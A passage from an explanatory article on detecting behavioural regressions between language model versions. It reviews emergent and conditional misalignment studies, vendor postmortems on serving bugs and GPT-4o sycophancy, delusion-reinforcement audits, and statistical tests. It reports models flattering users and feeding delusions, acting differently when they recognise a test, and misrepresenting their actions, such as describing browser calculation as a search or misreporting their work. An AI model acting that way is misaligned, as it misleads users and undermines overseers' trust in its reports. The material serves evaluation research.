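Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the effect in GPT-4o. They then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and compared the two kinds of training by having the models complete 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code with both seeds. Both have over 200 billion parameters. Three other models showed the same difference with only one seed.

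Other replications also give mixed results. Kaplan cites a study by Dickson of nine smaller open models, in which training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers only from 0.07% to 0.68%. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Dickson also found that the educational control had a significantly higher rate than the unmodified models, unlike in the original experiment.

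The topic of the training data matters a great deal. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models in Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiment misaligned, though their test sentences about safety and harm overlap with that topic. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the misaligned rate of Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%.

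### Changes that a small probe catches

The financial-advice result favours narrow suites. A tester could discover that something was badly wrong by asking a handful of general questions, without knowing that someone had trained the model on bad investment tips.

The broadest test of this so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, most of them harmful in some narrow way, which gave 104 altered models. They measured each with the eight standard questions and with 3,202 items on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour they compared the rate after fine-tuning, r′, with the rate before, r, and expressed the rise as a share of the room left for it to rise:

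$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

They also left out items on the same subject as the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice couldn't score as broadly misaligned just by giving more of it.

The misaligned rate on the eight questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average Δ across the eight behaviours, nearly as high as the 0.90 for a set of 56 questions. This is much better evidence for a small probe than correlations between benchmark scores, because Δ measures how far a model has moved from its own starting point.

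There are two reasons not to rely on this too much. Researchers already knew that the datasets could cause emergent misalignment, and ordinary updates may not produce changes that spread in the same way. The models also differed widely in how easily they changed, from an average Δ of 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. A probe can therefore get a high correlation partly by distinguishing susceptible models from resistant ones, which is easier than distinguishing two updates of the same model. When Domingues and colleagues averaged over the models, the eight questions and the full measurement gave different results for which dataset had caused more change in 21% of dataset pairs.

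### Changes where no probe looks

The eight questions were much worse at showing *which* behaviours had changed. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of altered models with identical rates on the eight questions, and in 68% of those pairs the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The questions explained 79% of the variation in hostility to humans but only 28% of the variation in deception, perhaps because several of the standard questions invite fantasies of power and violence.

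Two datasets scored 0.00 on the eight questions even though fine-tuning on them changed the models' behaviour. Discrimination rose by 0.18 after fine-tuning on insecure code, the subject of the original experiment, and deception rose by 0.31 after fine-tuning on the mathematics dataset. The models already gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time before fine-tuning, so a Δ of 0.31 corresponds to a rise of only roughly 9 to 17 percentage points, though that is still a large change for the eight questions to miss completely.

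Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar split between two tests. Across their code experiments, 15 combinations of model and seed got significantly worse on at least one of their alignment test and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Seven got worse on the alignment test, 13 on TruthfulQA, and only five on both, so using either test alone would have missed some of them. Averaging over many behaviours doesn't solve the problem, because a change in a few of them may not show up in the average, as happened with the overall score in Kaplan's preliminary run.

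Some changes in behaviour are narrow from the start. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that fine-tuning on examples of *good* behaviour made models worse, mainly on the topic of the examples. For one small Llama model, the misaligned rate on privacy questions was 31.2% after training on well-behaved answers about privacy and 13% after training on safety. A suite without privacy questions could easily have missed this.

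A change in behaviour can also depend on a question's context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python code. With the same prompt, the rate was 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

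In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. They also retested the educational control with GPT-4.1 and found significant misalignment when the prompts stated an educational purpose. The original study had reported that control as clean because its prompts did not state such a purpose.

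These experiments are artificial, but the difficulty they expose is general. Repeating the road-trip question thousands of times would make the estimate for that question more precise but never reveal the problem with fishing trips. The standard questions were suitable, since they revealed the misalignment immediately under a different system prompt. A tester with a fixed budget may therefore learn more by asking the same questions in several contexts, such as a coding task or a request for structured output, than by asking each one more often in the same context.

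On this evidence, a flag from a narrow suite is much more informative than a clean result. Suppose one update in ten causes a serious unwanted change somewhere, and a suite flags half of those updates along with 5% of the harmless ones. A flag raises the probability of a serious change from 10% to about 53%, but a clean result lowers it only to about 5.5%. The assumed detection rate of one half is close to that of Schreiber and Goldstein's alignment test, which caught seven of 15 changes, and those 15 include only the changes that at least one of their two tests detected.

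## Changes in behaviour that existing suites missed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of changes that made their chatbots worse and that their own tests missed. The two companies can run far larger suites than an outside tester can, and they know what they changed and when, but in most of these cases users noticed the problem first.

### Three serving bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, three bugs entered the systems that run Claude. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, they were faults in the infrastructure alone:

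- **Routing.** From 5 August, an error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming feature, conversations of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load raised that share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it reached 16%.
- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the reply, or an obvious syntax error in a program.
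- **Token selection.** In late August, Anthropic rewrote the code that chooses each token. The new code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes made the software lose track of the most probable tokens, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, and engineers had removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

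Before releasing changes like these, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks. Engineers also tried the system by hand and released changes to a small group first. Anthropic says that its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a suite scores only the final answer, a reply that makes a mistake partway through and then corrects it still gets full marks, even though the reader sees the mistake.

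The routing error would have been hard to detect from an average score even if the misrouted replies had been useless. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 items through the live service and the model normally gets 80% right. With 0.8% of requests affected, about eight items go to the wrong servers. If the model fails all eight, the score falls by 0.64 points, which is half the standard error of 1.3 points. At the peak, when 16% of requests were affected, a 10-point loss of accuracy on those items would lower the score by 1.6 points, only slightly more than the standard error.

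The same error reached many more users than these figures suggest. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, a user who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of at least one bad reply. Over the whole episode, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Routing was also "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones. As a result, some users got repeated bad replies while others got none, a difference that an average over requests can't show.

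Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. The token-selection bug was especially hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

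Anthropic reversed the faulty changes during September. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process, developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Some public trackers run such tests daily from outside. Testing the live system is needed to catch a routing error, because a test on a correctly configured server will pass even when other requests are being sent to the wrong server.

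### Three product changes in Claude Code

The next episode affected the product around the model. Between March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that led users to complain of worse answers. Claude Cowork and a toolkit for building agents were affected too, but the API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to Claude, was not. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates and the results of testing before release:

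| Change | In effect | Result of testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse answers, much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning deleted from sessions that had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | No problem found |
| System prompt told the model to write less | 16 to 20 April | No decline in several weeks of tests |

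The tests did detect the effect of lower reasoning effort. Anthropic decided that the shorter waits were worth a small loss of quality, told users about the change in the product, and found that many of them disagreed. More testing of the same kind wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss.

Existing suites missed a bug that deleted Claude's older reasoning. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete the older parts once, when a user returned after a long break, to make resuming the session cheaper. The bug repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and it made odd choices of tools.

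This change had passed reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only when a session was resumed after being idle for over an hour. Ordinary suites start a new session for each item, so they never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One of them, a display change, suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

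The repeated deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Monitoring the amount of processing used might therefore have revealed the problem sooner than testing answer quality.

The instruction to write less limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 words. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Anthropic gives no margin of error for the drop. If it ran many evaluations, one might have shown a drop by chance, though a drop in both models makes that less likely.

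The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline with no clear cause. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The company credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples online. An outsider who ran a suite through the API during these weeks could have correctly reported no change there, even though Claude Code users were right that the product's behaviour had changed.

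Anthropic plans to run a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It will test changes that might reduce the quality of answers for longer and release them gradually. More staff will use the exact public version. Anthropic did not announce a test of resumed sessions, but it tried its automated code reviewer on the change that had caused the bug. Opus 4.7 found the fault when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

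### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April.

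OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the update had gone through: tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality; safety evaluations; and hands-on sessions with experienced staff. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

The tests of behaviour "generally looked good", and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were working on related problems. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results from users and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

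The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because flattery can raise approval. Suppose an update makes replies less useful, which lowers approval by 2 points, and more flattering, which raises it by 5. The worse model then scores 3 points higher. OpenAI's update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test's measures included ratings of the same kind, so the test shared a bias with the training it was supposed to check. A larger sample of users would only have made the misleading result more precise.

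OpenAI had tested the parts of the update separately, and each looked beneficial. It thinks that together they may have caused the sycophancy by weakening the main training signal that had limited it. Anthropic similarly says that its instruction to write less did damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. Testing each change alone can't rule out this kind of interaction.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions. It also planned to have volunteers try some models before release. A sycophancy test that only checks whether the model keeps a correct answer when a user objects would not show whether it encourages users to act on impulse.

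### Long conversations in the app and through the API

Flattery and encouragement of this sort may do the most harm in long conversations, which few suites include. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT reinforced delusions and conspiracy theories over 20 turns. Each conversation began with one of 14 opening messages, including one from a user who believed that lifts were stopping on the floors they thought of. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking but wouldn't start it.

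The team ran every opening message with GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the ChatGPT website and the API, which made 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. For the website, research assistants copied each message across by hand. Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3. The score for a behaviour is the total strength per turn, averaged over C conversations of T turns:

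$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_{t,c}$$

Here s is the total strength of that behaviour in turn t of conversation c. One reply can contain several instances, so a score can exceed 3. These are the totals, with standard errors in brackets:

| Model and route | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, website | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
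| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, website | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o's score for suggesting outside help was 0.81 on the website but 0.02 through the API. The evidence that GPT-5 also behaved differently between the two is much weaker. Its harmful scores are almost the same, and its helpful scores differ by 1.83, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the two sets of conversations are independent. A tester who used only the API would have overestimated how much better GPT-5 was than GPT-4o for people using the website.

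The ChatGPT website can add its own system prompt, tools and safety filters, so its behaviour can differ from the API's even though OpenAI describes the API version of GPT-5 in this study as the one "currently used in ChatGPT". OpenAI had said that it might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this happens through the API. Such switching could explain the website's intermediate scores for GPT-4o, but the audit can't show that it was the cause.

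Conversation length also mattered. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 reinforced delusions and escalated the conversation to a similar degree in the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so increasingly often as the conversation went on, yet their average scores for this behaviour were nearly equal. A suite of single prompts would have missed most of the difference between the two products.

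The audit also found that GPT-5, accessed through the API, showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in mid-August 2025. By early October, the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-5 did the grading for both figures. The human graders' October scores give a smaller ratio, about 2.6 to 1 in favour of helpful behaviour.

The August results came from Spiral-Bench, a project by Sam Paech, who later co-authored the audit that produced the October results. Because different teams made the two measurements, a difference in procedure could explain some of the reversal. It is less likely to be the main explanation, because the comparison used the same 14 opening messages and GPT-4o's results through the API were about the same on both dates. A general difference in how the teams ran the conversations should have affected GPT-4o as well.

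Kirgis and colleagues tested gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias that OpenAI intends to move whenever ChatGPT's model changes, and in this case the change was an improvement. They therefore go too far in concluding that attention to safety testing is "practically for naught" if a model can change this much under the same name. Their result is a good reason to date any finding about such an alias and to repeat the test.

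The audit also had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, and its simulated user may not behave like real people in distress. The two human graders often disagreed. Their scores correlated at just 0.09 for harmful advice, but at 0.52 for the harmful and helpful totals. The main results held whichever grader the team used.

### Causes of the misses

Most of these misses have one or more of four causes. A fifth, a model that behaves differently when it seems to be under test, is a more general concern:

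| Cause | Example | A test that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | Claude Code's lost reasoning; GPT-4o's escalation late in conversations | Long sessions, including some resumed after a break |
| Wrong access route | Claude Code's changes, for anyone testing through the API | The same items sent through the product |
| Too small a share of traffic | Anthropic's routing error | Separate scores for each group of servers |
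| Quality never scored | GPT-4o's flattery | New items, and people's impressions of the replies |
| Prompts that look like tests | No known role in these incidents | Replies to real conversations |

The causes can combine, as with Claude Code's lost reasoning, which a tester could find only by using the right product in a long session. A suite can also miss a fault because the replies it collects are short. If a bug corrupts one token in 10,000, a suite of 100 questions with five-token answers has a 5% chance of producing a corrupted token. With 1,000-token answers, the same suite would produce about ten, though the tester would still need a scoring rule that detected them.

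Scoring each server separately helps reveal a fault on a few servers, for the same reason that scoring each category of requests separately helps reveal a problem in a rare one. The provider can send items to particular servers, but an outside tester usually can't.

A prompt that looks like a test may make a model behave better than it would in ordinary use. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with almost 100% of items from traditional evaluations made mostly of artificial prompts. Good results on such items are weaker evidence about ordinary use, although recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently on it.

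OpenAI's remedy is to replay real conversations. It takes recent conversations from users who allow this, strips out identifying details, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and used the method to predict how often new models would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were about tenfold.

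Replaying conversations would also have shown, before GPT-5.1 was released, that the model sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. OpenAI found no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations it analysed. Realistic prompts can reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, provided someone looks through the replies for surprises.

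The method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so rarer failures still need targeted tests. It also tests only one reply at a time, and the earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model, so it can miss a new model's tendency to lead a user further astray with each turn. OpenAI says simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve its estimates in early experiments, but the audit of long conversations is a reason to keep checking whether it would.

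Outside testers have no access to private conversations. When OpenAI tried the same method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still accurate enough to give outsiders a rough idea of how common a problem is.

### Changes that tests caught

Incidents like these can't show how often suites fail, because companies publish postmortems about the changes that got through. If a company's tests stopped 95 of 100 harmful changes, outsiders might read only about the other five. The published record is also biased in the opposite direction, because nobody writes a postmortem about a change that neither the tests nor the users noticed.

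Occasionally the public learns that tests caught a problem before release. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model was less lazy but fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in how it reported its work to them. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, and they did not usually block a release.

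## Statistical tests for a change between two versions

A tester who runs one suite on two versions of a model gets two averages. The obvious way to compare them is to work out a margin of error for each, as if they were polls of two different towns. But both versions answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A lucky or unlucky choice of questions therefore moves both scores together and largely cancels in the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the difference between the averages as

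$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{N}$$

Here s_A and s_B are the two versions' scores on a single item, and N is the number of items. The formula for separate samples leaves out the covariance, so it overstates the error whenever the versions tend to succeed on the same items. A tester who has kept the score for every item can calculate the covariance without further testing.

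### Losses and gains

Take again an update that breaks 60 items out of 1,000 and repairs 40, and suppose that each version gets about half the items right:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | d = 450 | b = 60 (losses) |
| **Old version wrong** | c = 40 (gains) | a = 450 |

Accuracy falls from 51% to 49%. The change is (b − c)/N, so the 900 items on which the versions agree have no effect on it.

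If the two versions are equally accurate over the whole population of items, then P_b + P_d = P_c + P_d, where each P is the probability that an item lands in that cell. It follows that P_b = P_c. An item that flips is then as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a fair coin. Given b + c flips, the number of losses follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2, and the chance of seeing at least b of them is

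$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

This is the exact one-sided version of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, and Kübler and colleagues recommend it for detecting declines. In the example, p is the chance of at least 60 heads in 100 tosses, about 0.028. That is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the tester would report a significant decline. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if accuracy hasn't changed, not the probability that accuracy hasn't changed.

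Assuming no real change, the paired standard error is √(b + c)/N, or 1.0 point. The formula for separate samples gives 2.2 points. With that figure, the same 2-point drop has a p-value of about 0.19, so a tester who compared only the averages would have dismissed it.

How much pairing helps depends on how often the versions disagree. These three results all show a 2-point drop on 1,000 items:

| Losses | Gains | Paired standard error | One-sided p |
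|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.4 points | 0.000001 |
| 60 | 40 | 1.0 points | 0.028 |
| 260 | 240 | 2.2 points | 0.20 |

Pairing gives no benefit in the last row. Two unrelated models with 50% accuracy would disagree on half the items, as the formula for separate samples assumes.

The one-sided test detects only a decline. A tester who wants to detect a change in either direction has to double the p-value, which gives 0.057 in the example and is above the threshold. The tester has to choose between the two tests before seeing the results, because picking the direction afterwards doubles the number of false alarms.

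McNemar's test also can't detect changes that balance out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in half of those their scores differed on more than 7% of the items. In the most extreme case, on 198 questions, 17% of the items went from correct to incorrect and 17% went from incorrect to correct. McNemar's test correctly finds no evidence of a decline there, although a third of the scores changed.

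### Compressed models and harmless reruns

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on models compressed to make them cheaper to run. They used six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total, except for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which they tested on five benchmarks with 20,282 items. As null tests, they reran the smaller Llama model in four ways that in theory change nothing: the same command a second time, different serving software, one graphics chip instead of eight, and an older type of chip.

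Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the items flipped in each of the four reruns. In the plain repeat, all but three of the 331 flips were on mathematics problems, probably because the model has to write out a solution to these, so an early difference can grow. Losses and gains were roughly balanced in every rerun, and the test flagged none of the reruns.

The p-values here come from adding up the losses and gains across all the benchmarks:

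| Model and change | Flips | Drop in accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same command again | 1.3% | −0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, older chips | 2.7% | −0.14 points | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating-point format | 8.7% | −0.04 points | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | 9.0% | 0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 points | under 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit floating-point format | 3.2% | 0.20 points | 0.063 |
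| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | 4.2% | 0.29 points | 0.025 |
| Mistral Small, 4-bit weights | 10.6% | 0.87 points | 0.00001 |

Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The cache stores the numbers this step uses from the earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

Flips alone are a poor guide to whether a model has got worse. Two compressed versions of the small Llama model flipped almost the same share of items, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second lost accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) treated accuracy differences of up to 2% as negligible and flips of 5% or more as significant. Kübler and colleagues turned these figures into two rules for comparison. The flip rule would have flagged the small version that lost no accuracy, and neither rule would have detected the 0.29-point drop in the large model.

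That drop came from 453 losses and 395 gains. Kübler and colleagues conclude that declines of about 0.3 points can be "confidently attributed to actual degradations rather than noise". A p-value of 0.025 doesn't justify that confidence, because they tested 13 compressed versions. Even if none had got worse, there would be a 28% chance of at least one p-value that low. The drop is probably still real, because the same change clearly harmed the smaller model.

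For the large Llama model with 4-bit weights, accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. Kübler and colleagues suspected a bug in the serving software, since a spot check with other software showed a much smaller drop. A drop from 57% to 18% is obvious without a statistical test, but engineers can use the same procedure to look for smaller bugs whenever they change the serving code.

### Combining several tasks

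The **pooled** method adds up losses and gains across benchmarks. It gives every item the same weight, and the result doesn't depend on how the tester divides the items into tasks. It works best when an update makes the model slightly worse at everything. If performance gets worse on only one small task, flips from the other tasks can hide the decline.

The **largest-drop** method looks for the single task with the strongest evidence of decline. For each task i it calculates

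$$z_i = \frac{b_i - c_i}{\sqrt{b_i + c_i}}$$

and takes the largest value. With six tasks, one of them will often look bad by chance, so the largest z needs a stricter standard than a single test would. The method simulates thousands of results in which every flip is a coin toss, and records how often the largest simulated z is at least as big as the real one.

**Fisher's method** combines the p-values of the T separate tasks:

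$$\chi^2 = -2\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p_i$$

Fisher's method sums −2 ln(p) over the p-values from T tasks. If nothing has changed, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. One very small p-value can make the sum large, and so can several fairly small ones. In simulations with up to 20 tasks, the pooled test detected the most declines when all the tasks got worse, and the largest-drop test detected the most when only one did. Fisher's method came between them in both cases.

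The method used to combine benchmark results matters for the small Llama model with 8-bit weights. The model lost 17 correct answers and gained 4 on the GPQA science questions, but lost 138 and gained 163 on MMLU-Pro, a much larger general test. Pooling all six benchmarks gave 577 losses and 549 gains, with a p-value of 0.21. The largest-drop and Fisher methods both gave p-values of about 0.013.

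Kübler and colleagues propose flagging a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. That rule flags this version as degraded, although their discussion of the results doesn't mention it. Because a false alarm can come from any of the three tests, the rule guarantees only that the false alarm rate stays below 15%. The evidence comes mostly from 21 flips on one benchmark, so it would be sensible to run both versions on new science questions before concluding that compression degraded the model.

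### Related items

The binomial calculation assumes that the flips are independent. Suppose instead that the 1,000 items are 100 passages with ten questions each, and that the update breaks all ten questions on six passages and repairs all ten on four. There are still 60 losses and 40 gains, but they come from only ten independent events. The chance of at least six heads in ten fair coin tosses is 0.38, so almost no evidence of a decline remains.

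Real groups of items are rarely so uniform. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds up the changes within each group before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(D_i - \bar{D})\Big)^2}$$

D_i is the change in score on item i, and g runs over the groups. In the passage example, this gives 3.2 points instead of 1.0. Miller found that accounting for clustering roughly tripled the standard error of a single model's score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

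When items come in groups of equal size m, the variance of the mean score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the items were independent, where ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing 100 mathematics problems from a larger pool. When every problem came from a different template, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When ten templates supplied ten problems each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

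Qiu's figures are for one model's score. For a comparison, ρ must be the correlation between the *changes*. This may be much lower, since a template that is hard for both versions adds nothing to the difference, but it could also be high if an update alters how the model handles one kind of wording. Kaplan allows for related paraphrases by resampling whole questions when calculating intervals, a method that works badly with few groups. In Qiu's experiment, resampling ten templates produced 95% intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time. A tester who can choose should therefore use many sources with few items from each.

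### Several replies to each item

Random sampling of a model's outputs also causes items to flip between right and wrong. If the model's chance of getting an item right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the suite, two runs of the unchanged model will disagree on about a third of the items. On 1,000 items, that gives a paired standard error of 1.8 points, only slightly smaller than the 2.2 points for separate samples of items.

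Averaging K replies to each item reduces this part of the error. Miller's formula for the paired standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/K}{N}}$$

The σ² terms measure how much each version's score on a given item varies from one reply to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise. The other term, ω², measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from item to item. Wang calls this data noise, and collecting more replies per item cannot reduce it. For an unchanged model ω² is zero, so ten replies per item would cut the standard error in the example from 1.8 points to 0.6.

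Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two, especially between closely related models. When Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model on 500 programming tasks, the difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one prediction per task and 3.5 standard errors after averaging over five successive training checkpoints. For two typical models on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was about 11 points with separate samples and 8 with pairing. With both pairing and averaging, it was between 2 and 4 points.

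For a fixed number of calls to a model, new items reduce the error at least as much as repeats do, because they reduce both the noise from the choice of items and the noise from variation in the model's answers to the same item. Repeats make sense when good items are scarce or expensive to write. Miller points out that lowering the temperature is a worse solution, because it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the differences between items.

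Repeated replies don't count as extra items. If a tester ran a deterministic model ten times and entered every reply in the table, 60 losses and 40 gains would become 600 and 400, and the p-value would fall below one in a billion without any new evidence. Kübler and colleagues average the replies to each item first. Since these averages are no longer just 0 or 1, they replace the binomial calculation with a permutation test:

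1. Calculate the difference between the versions' average scores on each item, and then the mean of these differences.
2. Reverse the sign of each difference at random, as if the two versions had swapped labels on that item, and recalculate the mean.
3. Repeat this m times. If r of the shuffled means are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (r + 1)/(m + 1).

The permutation test also handles graded scores, such as marks out of ten. It gives almost the same p-values as McNemar's test on right-or-wrong scores, but can be far more sensitive on graded ones. Kübler and colleagues scored a model's free-form answers by their overlap with reference answers, and found that compressing the model lowered the average score from 59.2% to 55.3%. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.00001 for this drop, compared with 0.042 when each score was converted to a pass or fail and 0.023 when only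 which version scored higher on each item was counted.

If a model judge does the scoring, the choice of judge and the instructions it is given add further error. Messing (2026) examined two applications in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* and found that standard errors that ignored these sources were 53% to 70% too small. Some of this error should cancel when the same judge scores both versions, provided its error rates are the same for both.

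### Power and the minimum detectable change

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. For the one-sided paired test it is approximately

$$\text{power} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(1.645 - \frac{\delta}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)$$

where δ is the true drop and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard error of 1.0 point, a true drop of 2 points would produce a significant result about 64% of the time. With the 2.2 points for separate samples, it would do so only 23% of the time.

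The minimum detectable change is the smallest change that a test would find with a stated probability, called the power. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the power. Kaplan notes that 90% power requires a change 1.16 times as large, and 95% power requires one 1.29 times as large. These higher power levels suit a tester who thinks missing a dangerous change is worse than raising a false alarm.

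The number of items needed is about 7.85f/δ², where f is the share of items that flip:

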